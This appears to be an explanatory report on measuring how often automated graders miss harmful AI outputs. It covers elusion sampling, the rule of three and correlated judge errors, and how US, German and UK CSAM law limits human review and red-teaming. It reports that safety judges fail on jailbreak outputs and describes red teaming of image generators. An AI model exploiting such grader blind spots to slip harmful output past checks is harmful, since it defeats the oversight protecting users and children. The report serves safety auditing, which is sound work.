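# Legal and wellbeing limits on human review of harmful AI outputs

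## Why people must read outputs that a grader has passed

Companies that develop large language models need to know how often their models produce harmful material, such as instructions for building a weapon or sexual content involving children. A popular model produces far more text than any staff could read, so developers leave most of the checking to a grader, which is an automated classifier or a second AI model that labels each output harmful or harmless. Graders make mistakes, and the only direct way to measure how much harmful material they miss is for people to read some of the outputs they labelled harmless.

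Three things limit this reading. Laws on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) restrict who may view this material, few people have both the training and the permission to judge content about weapons, and reading disturbing material daily can damage the reader's mental health. How much these limits matter depends on the purpose of the reading and how much of it an audit needs.

### Graders and their misses

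A grader typically takes a user's request and the model's response and returns a label, or a score that the developer converts into a label. For example, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) used a judge that scored each response between 0 and 1, and counted scores above 0.5 as harmful. The developer then adds up the labels. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, the main metric for harmful requests is the share of responses that do not break the company's policies. Anthropic reports a similar "harmless response rate" for its Claude models.

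A miss is a harmful output that the grader labels harmless. The score counts each miss as a success, so misses make a model look safer than it is. False alarms have the opposite effect, so the total score can be roughly right even when the grader has missed many harmful outputs.

Graders differ widely in how many harmful outputs they miss. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio, compared an AI judge with human labels on 500 responses. The judge missed only 3 of the 186 that people considered unsafe, and raised 43 false alarms. On 270 responses, the judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) missed 26 harmful ones that human experts caught and wrongly flagged about ten, so the paper treats its harm figures as lower bounds. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle human rights, three of four AI judges missed violations more often than they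 raised false alarms, in one case by about twenty to one.

A developer also can't measure a grader's accuracy once and assume it holds everywhere. Safety judges usually agree well with people on standard test sets, but Schwinn and colleagues found that four of them performed close to chance on outputs from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Those judges were older open models, and current ones may well do better. But the researchers attribute the failure to a more general cause, which is that attacks produce outputs that differ from those the developers used to validate the judge.

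Most human review covers only outputs that an automated grader has flagged, so it can expose false alarms but not harmful outputs that the grader missed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of its internal AI agents each week, and that people read about 50 of them. Schwinn and colleagues gave 6,642 outputs that a first judge had flagged to human labellers, who found only 1,437 (22%) of them harmful. The team left out everything the first judge had passed, because most of it was refusals and labelling it would have been "prohibitively inefficient". That is a sensible way to spend a labelling budget, but the dataset contains no information about what the first judge missed.

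### Why a second grader cannot settle the count

A second model can check the outputs that the first one passed, but it may also miss harmful ones. Developers already do something similar. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes a setting that had switched off both the blocking and the logging of harmful biological content. Anthropic afterwards ran its model Claude Sonnet 5 over the human side of every affected chat. Nobody could have read all of those chats by hand, and a search of this kind finds real problems. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but that count excludes any harmful chats it passed.

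Graders do not err independently, so a statistician cannot simply use the pattern of two graders' disagreements to estimate how many harmful outputs both passed. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested judges from the GPT, Claude and Grok families, each of them right 91–93% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Three such judges carry about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. The task was to pick the better of two responses, not to label harm, but the correlation was slightly higher (0.60) on a second set of comparisons drawn from a safety dataset. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reached a similar result with a larger panel.

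*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies one way this happens: a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer. Judges can be wrong even when they all agree. For several kinds of harmful request, Schwinn and colleagues found that judges almost always agreed with one another but consistently disagreed with the human labels.

Statistical methods can correct for an imperfect judge, but they need true labels to compare with the judge's. The procedure in *Noisy but Valid* (2026) combines a large set of outputs that only the judge has labelled with another set that also has true labels. For harmful content, people have to provide the true labels. Auditors call these gold labels, meaning human judgements that the audit treats as the truth about an output.

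### How an elusion test works

Lawyers faced this problem before AI developers did. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over its relevant documents, often after software has sorted through millions of them, and the other side wants to know which relevant documents the software missed. *The Grossman–Cormack Glossary of Technology-Assisted Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2013) gave the field its standard vocabulary, including "elusion", the fraction of discarded documents that are relevant. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered a drug company to measure elusion. When the company objected to the cost, the court answered that any search will miss some relevant documents, that the number missed is unknown, and that the way to learn it is to sample the discarded documents at random.

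The same procedure works for a grader. Outputs that it labelled harmless are grader-negative outputs, the share of them that are in fact harmful is the elusion rate, and the audit is an elusion test:

1. The auditor collects all the grader-negative outputs from a test run or a period of use.
2. The auditor draws a random sample, in which every output has the same chance of selection.
3. People read each sampled output and give it a gold label, preferably without knowing what the grader decided.
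4. The auditor counts the misses and divides by the number of outputs read, which gives an estimate of the elusion rate.
5. The auditor computes an upper bound: the highest elusion rate that is still reasonably compatible with that count.

The outputs that staff read must be chosen at random. If staff picked out suspicious-looking outputs, they would probably find more of the grader's misses per hour, but they could not use the result to estimate how many misses are among the outputs that nobody read.

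A small elusion rate can still mean many misses. In the lawsuit O2COOL v. Deal Genius (text on FindLaw), one party read 2,397 discarded documents and found two that it should have handed over, an elusion rate of 0.08%. According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, the official supervising the exchange of documents applied that rate to a discarded pile of about 660,000, estimated about 530 misses, and was not reassured.

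### Elusion rate and miss rate

The elusion rate is easy to confuse with the grader's miss rate, which is the share of all harmful outputs that the grader misses. The counts below are invented.

| | In fact harmful | In fact harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader says harmful | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Grader says harmless | 100 | 99,550 | 99,650 |
| Total | 400 | 99,600 | 100,000 |

The same 100 outputs give an elusion rate of about 0.1% (100 out of 99,650) and a miss rate of 25% (100 out of 400). The elusion rate is tiny because nearly everything in the pool is harmless, so it would be tiny even for a rather poor grader.

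Now suppose that 5,000 of the 100,000 outputs were harmful and the grader caught 4,900 of them. The elusion rate would still be about 0.1%, but the miss rate would be 2%. Lee and Podolny also warn lawyers, in *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, that a low elusion rate may be a good sign, but the search may still need work if relevant documents were rare to begin with.

*TensorBound* (2026), a study of software bugs, shows with real data that a filter can pass its test and still miss a sizeable share of what it was meant to find. The study filtered a large collection of records, then read 600 of the records the filter had discarded and found four bugs of the kind it wanted, an elusion rate of 0.67%. The filter therefore passed its test, which required at least 95% of exclusions to be correct. But four misses in 600 meant about 45 in the whole discarded pile, compared with 264 bugs that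 the filter had kept. The filter had therefore missed an estimated 15% of the bugs (95% interval about 5% to 30%).

The denominator of a published error rate is not always clear. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports a "false negative rate" of 9.6% for its judge, which is 26 misses divided by all 270 responses. The paper's other figures imply that those 26 misses are about 13% of the harmful responses and nearly 30% of the responses the judge passed.

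An elusion test alone does not yield the miss rate, because the auditor also needs to know how many of the flagged outputs were actually harmful. In a hypothetical case from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, an auditor who samples only the discarded documents estimates that the review found 76% of the relevant material. The estimate falls below 50% when the auditor also checks the documents that reviewers marked as relevant.

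### The rule of three

An elusion test often finds no misses. The elusion rate may still be above zero, and the sample size determines how high it could be.

Call the true elusion rate *p*. The chance that a randomly drawn output is not a miss is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* draws in a row contain no miss is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

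(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

With any higher elusion rate, a clean sample would turn up less than one time in twenty. The exact solution, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for small medical trials, is *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>. A shortcut comes from taking natural logarithms of both sides, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05. The right-hand side is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the term ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. Hence *np* ≈ 3, and

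*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. Drug-safety specialists use it when a trial turns up no case of a particular side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. (The formula assumes that the pool is much larger than the sample. For smaller pools there is an exact version, which *TensorBound* used.)

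Reading 300 passed outputs and finding no misses thus bounds the elusion rate at about 1 in 100. A bound of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 readings, and 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Legal reviewers have long favoured a sample of 2,399 documents, a habit that *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls an "odd fixation". A sample of that size with no misses gives a bound of about 1 in 800. Researchers who study AI judges often read far fewer outputs. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), which tests judges that check answers against source documents, could only bound the error rate among passed answers at about 10%, which corresponds to about 30 readings.

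One miss in 3,000 readings raises the bound from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630, and two misses raise it to about 1 in 475.

Even if an auditor finds no harmful outputs in a sample, the grader may still have missed a large share of them. Suppose the auditor reads 3,000 of the 99,650 grader-negative outputs in the table and finds none that are harmful. With a bound of 0.1%, there could still be about 100 harmful outputs among the 99,650. Since the grader caught 300, it would have missed 100 of 400, or 25%.

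### What the bound assumes

When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how many patients the researchers studied and how thoroughly they checked for side effects. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients and assumes the checking was adequate. For an elusion test, that involves three assumptions.

The first assumption is that someone reads every output in the sample. If the sample has 3,000 outputs and some stay unread, the auditor has fewer than 3,000 clean readings, and the unread outputs may differ from the rest. The assumption fails when the sample includes outputs that the law forbids people to view or keep.

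The second assumption is that the reader can judge the outputs correctly. Suppose a reader recognises only half of the harmful ones. The chance of a clean sample is then (1 − *p*/2)<sup>*n*</sup>, the bound doubles to 6/*n*, and 3,000 readings support a claim of 1 in 500 at best. A reader without the right scientific training may be unable to tell a workable weapons instruction from a useless one, and few people with that training are available and have permission to look.

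The third assumption is that the gold label is right, which depends on how harm is defined and how carefully people read. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled outputs by whether the model was trying to comply with a harmful request, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. An audit of real-world danger would label some of those outputs differently. Small error rates also matter when misses are rare. If readers wrongly call 1 harmless output in 200 harmful, a sample of 3,000 will contain about 15 false misses, compared with about 3 real ones at an elusion rate of 1 in 1,000. Sometimes the reference label is wrong and the grader is right. *Eval-Pair Matrix* reports that a human review of 25 apparent false alarms found no genuine ones, mostly because the judge had caught a real error that the label did not cover. Harm to readers can also lead to wrong labels, because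 a distressed or exhausted reader may skim, look away or grow numb to the material.

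## What the law on child sexual abuse material does to an audit

In the United States it is a federal crime to knowingly possess, view, send or receive a sexual image of a child, and the law makes no exception for people testing an AI system. If a reader in an elusion test finds such an image, the company must report it, store it securely and limit who can see it. The auditors can count the item as a miss, but many of their usual next steps are risky or illegal, such as asking a second person to check the label, adding the item to a test set or sending it to an outside auditor.

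These rules mostly cover images, so a company faces far fewer legal restrictions when it audits a text-only chatbot than when it audits an image generator, even if both audits look for the same kind of harm.

### What federal law prohibits

The main statute is section 2252A of *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, which makes it a crime to knowingly possess "child pornography", the older legal term for CSAM, or to knowingly access it "with intent to view". The maximum sentence is normally 10 years in prison, or 20 if an image shows a child who is under 12 or has not reached puberty. Sending or receiving the material carries a minimum of 5 years and a maximum of 20, even for a first offence. Prosecutors must prove that the person acted knowingly, but not that they had a sexual or commercial motive.

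Section 2256(8) defines the term. In the appeals court decision *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Judge Lee (2026) notes that the definition covers only a "visual depiction" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The definition includes images made using a real child and computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from images of a real child. It also includes images altered so that an identifiable child appears to be engaged in sexual conduct, for example by putting a child's face on an adult's body.

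Section 2252A has a defence for someone who had fewer than three images, acted promptly and in good faith, and either took reasonable steps to destroy them or reported them to a law enforcement agency. The person must not have kept a copy or let anyone except law enforcement see the images. An auditor who found a single image might be able to use this defence, but it would not cover a large audit. A sample of 3,000 outputs might contain three misses, and if all three were CSAM images, the auditor could not use the defence. It also covers only possessing or viewing the material, not sending or receiving it.

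Another defence covers images made without using a real child. Many AI-generated images might qualify, but a defendant has to raise the defence in court, after giving notice at least 14 days before trial, and it is not available for altered images of identifiable children. It is also of little help to a reader deciding what to do with an image on the screen, because the reader usually can't tell how it was made. Mithani (2025) reports in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that many generated images come from open-source models whose training data contained real abuse images. A prosecutor might therefore argue that real children were used to make them.

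Neither defence is a research exemption. Mithani found no federal protection for companies or researchers who want to test whether a model can produce CSAM. According to Mithani, the only group with federal authorisation to handle the material is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that receives reports of it. Arkansas law has an exception for adversarial testing, but it does not protect anyone from federal prosecution. Proposed federal safe harbours would fill part of this gap.

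### One image in an audit

Suppose a company that runs an image generator wants to know what its grader misses. It draws a random sample of images that users requested and the grader passed, and one of them is a photorealistic sexual image of a child.

Drawing an audit sample that contains an illegal image probably creates no criminal liability. The company's servers hold the image, but the offences in section 2252A require knowledge, and nobody at the company knows what the image is. Companies also have no duty to monitor or search what their users produce, according to PolicyRisk's summary of *Title 18, §2258A*, the section on reporting.

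A reader then opens the image. The grader has labelled it harmless and nearly everything else in the sample really is harmless, so the reader has no reason to expect CSAM and is not knowingly accessing it. The first reading in an elusion test is therefore fairly safe. (Someone who reviews outputs that a grader has already flagged as CSAM is in a different position, because they expect to find it.)

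Once the reader recognises the image, the company's legal position changes. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), a provider must act "as soon as reasonably possible" after it obtains "actual knowledge" of facts that point to certain offences. The *CyberTipline Modernization Act of 2018* describes these as facts showing an "apparent violation" of listed sections, including 2252A. Because the violation only has to be apparent, the company should not wait until it knows whether the child is real.

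The company sends its report to NCMEC's CyberTipline. The prosecution of Steven Anderegg began with such a report, in which Meta flagged images that an Instagram user had sent to a minor and noted that at least one looked computer-generated. A company that knowingly fails to make a required report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first offence and up to $1 million for a repeat offence if its service has at least 100 million monthly users. For smaller services, the maximum fines are $600,000 and $850,000.

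After reporting the image, the company must keep it for one year. The *REPORT Act* (2024) extended this period from 90 days, mainly to give investigators time to follow up. During that year, the company must store the material securely and limit who can access it. It may keep the material longer only to reduce or prevent online child sexual exploitation.

All of these duties fall on a "provider". The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for this part of the law rely on older categories from communications law, which cover services that carry electronic communications and services that store or process data for the public. A company that offers an image generator over the internet plausibly belongs in the second category. A university group that runs a downloaded model on its own computers probably doesn't, and neither does a consultant who audits someone else's model. They have no duty to report under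 this section, but they also lack its legal protection.

### Second readings, test sets and outside auditors

*18 U.S.C. § 2258B*, as published by Counsel Stack, protects a provider and its directors, officers, employees and agents from civil claims and criminal charges that arise from their reporting and preservation responsibilities. Without this protection, a company that followed the instruction to keep an image for a year could be guilty of possessing it. But the subsections that Lexaris reproduces withdraw the protection from anyone who acts for a purpose unrelated to those responsibilities, and require the provider to minimise the number of employees with access to the images.

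Congress wrote these rules for companies that find CSAM, report it and do nothing else with it. Auditors have other uses for the images, and their legal risk depends on what they want to do with them.

Auditors often want a second reading because comparing two independent labels helps them measure how reliable the readers are. The company can argue that a second reading is part of its reporting duty if the reader is confirming that the company should report the image, but that argument is much weaker if the only purpose is to calculate how often readers agree. The second reader would be knowingly accessing a suspected CSAM image, and the company would be giving access to one more employee when the law requires it to minimise the number who have it. The first reader could not rely on the defence for fewer than three images, because they would lose it by showing the image to a colleague.

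A company might avoid this problem by assigning two readers to every sampled output from the start and not telling either what the other has seen, so that both could open the image without expecting CSAM. This would work only if the second reader opened the image before the first had reported it, and a company that delayed its report to protect its statistics would violate the duty to act as soon as reasonably possible.

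Storing the image in a test set is also risky. Developers normally collect the grader's misses and run each new version on them to see whether it has improved. A company could argue that a better CSAM grader helps to prevent child exploitation, the purpose for which the statute allows longer retention. It is unclear whether a court would agree, and regular use by an engineering team is hard to reconcile with the limits on access. The company's safest course is to record and count the miss but keep the image out of the test set, which means it can't test later versions of the grader on that image.

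Sending the image to an outside auditor is the clearest violation. The company would be distributing CSAM and the auditor would be receiving it, and each offence carries the five-year minimum. The defence for fewer than three images applies to neither offence. Section 2258B would be unlikely to protect the company, because an audit report is not a report to NCMEC. An auditor working under the company's direction might count as its "agent", but the protection would still cover only reporting and preservation, and the auditor would no longer be independent. Outside auditors therefore have to accept the company's own label for the image or rely on an organisation authorised to view it.

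These restrictions already slow down people who build detection tools. Thorn, a nonprofit that makes software for finding CSAM, told Mithani that when one of its models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are authorised to store and review the material. Thorn's staff would do more of the testing themselves, but they are unsure which parts are legally risky.

The law also gives companies a mild incentive not to look for CSAM. A company that never reads the outputs its grader passed won't gain actual knowledge of any CSAM among them, so it will have nothing to report. This probably matters little to large developers, which already report what they find. It may matter more to a smaller company deciding whether to run its first elusion test, because it would have to report each image it found, store it securely for a year and pay a legal bill.

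### Photorealistic images, drawings and text

An auditor looking for sexual content about children may find photorealistic images, drawings and text. American law treats the three differently from one another, largely because of a Supreme Court decision from 2002.

In 1996, Congress extended the ban on child pornography to any image that "appears to be" of a minor, including images made without a real child. The Supreme Court struck down that provision in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*. In earlier cases, the Court had allowed bans on child pornography because making it harms real children and each copy is a lasting record of the abuse. Images made without real children neither harm children in their production nor record abuse, so the Court held that the government could not ban them on the same grounds.

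The government also argued that abusers could use artificial images to seduce children, that the images might encourage paedophiles to commit crimes, and that a trade in them would sustain the market for real ones. It added that artificial images would make it harder to prosecute people for real ones, because nobody could prove which were which. The Court rejected all four arguments. It did not rule on altered images of real children, which remain illegal.

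Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law. The law rewrote the definition in section 2256(8) to cover computer-generated images that are "indistinguishable" from images of a real minor, wording that the Supreme Court has not ruled on. It also added section 1466A, which bans obscene images of minors, including drawings and cartoons, whether or not the child exists.

Under the Supreme Court's test, a work is legally obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, if it depicts or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if, taken as a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The First Amendment's protection of free speech does not generally cover obscene works. In the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, a man convicted of receiving obscene anime images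 argued that the law could not apply to him because the images showed no real children. The court answered that obscene images have no protection, whether the children in them are real or fictional. In March 2026 his lawyers, Hall and Carpenter (2026), filed a *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, asking the Supreme Court to review the case.

Anderegg's case tested section 1466A on AI-generated images. According to the government, he used the image generator Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of children, and sent some of them to a minor. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images and with transferring them to a minor. The trial court dismissed the possession charge, and the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal on 25 August in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The other three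 charges remain.

The court relied on *Stanley v. Georgia*, a 1969 decision that protects people who possess obscene material in their own homes. The government argued for an exception for AI-generated images of children, but the judges found that the Supreme Court had already rejected each of its arguments in *Free Speech Coalition*. The judges had misgivings about this result, and in a separate opinion Judge Lee and a colleague wrote that AI-generated images are now virtually indistinguishable from real ones and that guidance from the Supreme Court would help. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also called on the Supreme Court to clarify the law. No appeal to the Supreme Court was known as of early December 2026.

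The decision gives AI companies almost no protection, because it covers possession at home and not in a company's office. It would not help remote reviewers much either, since the company would have to send them the images, and *Stanley* does not give anyone a right to send or receive obscene material. The government also conceded that Anderegg's images did not show any actual child. A reviewer looking at an image from a random sample doesn't know this, and has to treat a photorealistic image as if the child might be real.

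Auditors have somewhat more freedom with drawings. A drawing that is not obscene is generally legal, and section 1466A is not on the list of offences that trigger a mandatory report. But obscenity depends on community standards and on the value of the whole work, so a reviewer can't reliably tell which drawings are illegal. A cautious company will probably apply its rules for photorealistic images to explicit drawings too.

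Text falls outside both statutes because they cover only visual depictions. The general obscenity laws can apply to written descriptions of sexual conduct, and in *United States v. Whorley* (2008) another federal appeals court upheld convictions that included some for text-only emails about the sexual abuse of children. But those laws mainly cover selling, sending and distributing obscene works, and it is not generally a federal crime for an employee to have and read such a text at work. Prosecutors would also have to show that the text had no serious scientific value, which would probably be hard for a file that a company was using to test a safety system.

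| | Photorealistic image | Drawing or cartoon | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it "child pornography" under section 2256(8)? | Yes, if it shows a real child or is indistinguishable from an image of one | Generally no | No |
| Is it a federal crime to possess it at work? | Yes, with a possible defence if no real child was used | Only if it is obscene | Generally no |
| Must a provider report it? | Yes, if there is an apparent violation | Generally no | Only if it reveals an apparent offence |
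| Can a company send it to an outside auditor? | No | Not if it is obscene | Usually, with some risk under obscenity law |

The table covers only US federal law. States have their own laws, and other countries differ in what they prohibit. Many legal frameworks and child-protection organisations use the term CSAM for text and audio as well as images, so a company that sends text to reviewers abroad can't assume that the American rule applies there.

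### Chatbots and image generators

For a chatbot that produces only text, a developer can run something close to a normal elusion test. Two people can read each sampled output, the developer can save the misses in a test set, and an outside auditor can usually check the labels. A low published elusion rate for sexual text about children can therefore be based on repeated human reading. A low rate for an image generator may be based on one person's brief look at each item, with no way for anyone else to confirm it.

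Text audits can still create legal duties. A conversation can reveal a real crime, for instance if a user mentions having abuse images or tells the chatbot about abusing a child and filming it. The company may then have to report it, even though its staff could legally read the text. The duty to preserve reported material covers the contents of the report, so the company also has to keep a reported conversation in restricted storage.

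Most popular chatbots now accept images, so a user may upload an abuse image and ask the model about it. A reader who opens the full conversation will see the image. The developer could reduce the legal risk by showing readers only the text, but readers may then be unable to judge whether the model's response was harmful. For example, a reply that looks like an innocent description of a photograph could be a miss if the photograph is CSAM.

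### Existing outputs and new test outputs

In the example so far, the image came from a user's request. Developers also test graders on outputs they generate themselves through red teaming, deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output. With images, this is legally much more dangerous than reviewing a random sample, because a red teamer who asks an image generator for sexual images of children intends to create them and knows what the result is likely to be before opening it. A reader who finds such an image in a random sample neither asked for it nor expected it.

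If the image is obscene, the tester may have committed the offence of producing it under section 1466A, which does not require a real child. One of the three remaining charges against Anderegg is for production, and the government alleges that he made his images by typing prompts into a generator, which is also how a red teamer works. A tester would have a very different motive, and a prosecutor might well decide not to bring a case, but the company would be relying on that discretion. Section 2258B would probably not help, because it protects reporting and preserving material and does not mention creating it. Altered images of real, identifiable children are riskier still, because the defence that no real child was used does not apply to them.

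Developers therefore have the most legal room to check outputs that ordinary users have already caused, and the least to check the outputs of deliberate attacks. This is a problem for measuring misses, because the jailbreak results of Schwinn and colleagues suggest that a grader most needs checking on attacks. A developer can run text attacks itself and read the results, but for images it may have to wait until real users attack the model successfully, and the sample it checks may not include any of their outputs.

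### Liability of providers in Germany

American statutes focus on people who make, hold or pass on the material. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people who build and run a model are criminally responsible under German law for what its users make with it. Two public prosecutors and two legal scholars separately analysed a scenario in which a user generates realistic CSAM with an image model. They then changed one feature at a time, such as how the developer had published the model or whether the service stored its outputs, and settled their disagreements together.

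According to the paper, the user is the main offender, but the person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding the offence. German criminal law applies only to individuals, so in a company this would be its legal representative. The person must have acted intentionally, though it can be enough that they foresaw the misuse and accepted it. A conviction is unlikely if the provider keeps its content moderation up to date, and more likely if moderation is weak or missing. Terms of use that forbid CSAM do not protect the provider, and may even show that it foresaw the risk. This is one group's reading of the statutes, and the group knew of no criminal proceedings against a provider of generative AI.

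The finding most relevant to an audit is that a provider is not criminally liable for stored outputs that contain CSAM if it doesn't know about them. Once it has actual knowledge, it must block or remove the material without delay. The American rules also depend on actual knowledge, but they require the company to preserve the image for a year after reporting it. A company that operates in both countries could perhaps satisfy both sets of rules by moving the image into locked storage, which blocks access without destroying it. Under either set of rules, it could not leave the image in an ordinary audit dataset.

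Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also recommend red teaming as one way to reduce a provider's risk. They do not discuss whether the red teamers would be committing a crime. In their analysis, the main offender is whoever intentionally asks the model for the image, and a tester who did so would seem to be in the same position as the user.

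## Legal permission to test for abuse material

The United Kingdom has gone further than the United States or Germany towards letting people test AI systems for CSAM. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows ministers to authorise testers and give them a defence to the crimes they would otherwise risk committing. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DWF. The defence does not exist yet because ministers have to create it through regulations. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have made any regulations or named a tester.

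In the United States, a comparable protection is still a proposal. Supporters want Congress to pass a safe harbour, which would protect testers from liability if they met set conditions.

### Why the UK needed a new defence

According to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, British law makes it illegal to generate or possess CSAM even when the child in it is wholly invented. People with a legitimate reason to possess or show such an image already had a defence, but it did not cover making one, which is what a tester does when a prompt to an image generator succeeds.

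Testers who create illegal images in the course of their work could face prosecution, according to Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister who took the change through the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*). The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds CSAM online and gets it removed, raised the same concern about images created by accident when it welcomed the plan (IWF, 2025). AISI reports that most companies have instead relied on "indirect and imperfect methods".

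The government's first version of the power covered only CSAM. In November 2025 it proposed a broader one. In *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter to another member of the Lords, Hanson (2025) says this version would also cover extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and advice on grooming children. This helps with audits because a random sample of a model's outputs can contain any of these.

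### Who could become a tester

Section 111 of the Act lets the Secretary of State, a senior government minister, make regulations that give defences to "persons who are authorised" to carry out testing. It does not limit who can be authorised. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as candidates. Officials could also do the testing, according to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, which the Home Office wrote to explain the power to Parliament.

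AISI expects the government to authorise only "a small number of organisations". Universities and commercial auditors are not in any of these accounts, though the Act's wording would allow ministers to authorise them. If ministers leave them out, only a few charities and government teams could independently check a developer's results.

Both Houses of Parliament have to approve the regulations in draft, because the regulations will create a defence to serious crimes and may create new offences. The minister can then authorise individual testers without another vote. The Home Office memorandum calls this "essentially a contractual or regulatory process" and argues that ministers need to be able to add testers quickly. Section 111 does not require ministers to publish the testers' names, so unless the regulations do, outsiders may not know whether a company that reports a low rate of CSAM had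 permission to look for it properly.

Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own criminal laws, but the government wants one system for the whole UK. In *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter to a Scottish Parliament committee, the policing minister (Jones, 2026) rejects giving Scottish ministers a parallel power, arguing that separate criteria would create legal uncertainty for testers who work across the UK. Jones also rejects a Scottish veto, saying that waiting for consent could delay changes to the rules as the technology develops. UK ministers need only consult the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on matters within those authorities' powers.

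### Conditions, fees and penalties

The Act leaves nearly all the practical rules to the regulations. They may attach conditions to an authorisation, or let the minister set conditions case by case. They may also let the minister change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and charge fees to recover the system's running costs. AISI and the Home Office plan to work with outside experts to design conditions that stop illegal images from leaking, limit what testers do and protect testers' wellbeing.

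The regulations may create criminal offences for breaches of conditions, but only ones that carry a fine. The Home Office had in mind an authorised tester who fails "substantially" to follow the safety conditions. The Act does not settle whether such a tester would also lose the defence. A tester who kept it would face only the fine, but one who lost it could be prosecuted for the underlying crime because of a serious lapse in storage or record-keeping.

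### Which offences the defence could cover

Section 112 lists the offences, which include most of the steps in an audit. The table gives the main offences for England and Wales.

| Step in an audit | Offence it could involve | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a model until it makes a photorealistic image | Making an indecent photograph of a child (Protection of Children Act 1978) | Yes |
| Showing the image to a second reader or sending it to an outside auditor | Showing or distributing it (same Act) | Yes |
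| Keeping the image in a test set | Possessing it (Criminal Justice Act 1988) | Yes |
| Keeping a drawing or cartoon | Possessing a prohibited image of a child (Coroners and Justice Act 2009) | Yes |
| Keeping a chatbot's written advice on abusing children | Possessing a "paedophile manual" (Serious Crime Act 2015) | Yes |
| Holding a model that someone has adapted to make CSAM | Possessing a CSA image-generator (Sexual Offences Act 2003) | Yes |
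| Keeping realistic pornography in which an adult pretends to be under 16 | A new offence under section 107 of the 2026 Act | No |

American law makes it very risky for a company to show an image to a second reader, send it to an outside auditor or store it for later tests. British regulations could permit all three, but may not, since the defence can be narrower than the list. The earlier version of the power expressly mentioned keeping information in connection with a test. Section 111 does not, but it covers activities "in connection with" testing, which probably includes storage.

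A chatbot's written instructions for grooming a child are generally legal to possess in the United States, but possessing them in Britain can be a crime. A British auditor faces less risk with such text than with images, because the offence already has a defence for anyone with a legitimate reason to hold the item. Still, a British audit of a text-only chatbot needs legal advice that an American audit could perhaps do without.

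Possessing a model adapted to make CSAM is also a new offence. It carries a maximum sentence of five years and had not come into force by late August 2026. The UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) states that the offence is not aimed at ordinary AI developers. It presents the testing defence mainly as a way for organisations to possess such models and find out what they can do, which is closer to forensic work on criminals' tools than to an audit of a commercial product.

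The offence in the last row may be a gap in the defence. An auditor looking at a realistic sexual image often can't tell whether it shows a child or an adult pretending to be one, and the defence as it stands could cover only images of a child. Ministers can add offences to the list by regulations, and they have time to add this one because it was also not yet in force in August 2026.

### Testing a model and auditing live outputs

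Section 111 protects people who test technology for either of two purposes. The first is investigating whether someone made or adapted it to create prohibited material, which describes the forensic work. The second is "testing whether it may be used to create" such material, or to help create it. An elusion test has a different purpose, which is to measure how often a grader passes harmful outputs. The auditor may already know that the model can produce them.

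An authorised tester might attack an image generator with thousands of prompts, run the grader on the results and have people review a random sample of what the grader passed. This fits the wording fairly well if the "technology" is the whole product, including its grader, because each illegal image the grader misses is one that a user could have obtained. The government's stated reasons support this reading, since the Home Office memorandum says developers cannot "verify the effectiveness of any interventions", and a grader that blocks images is an intervention.

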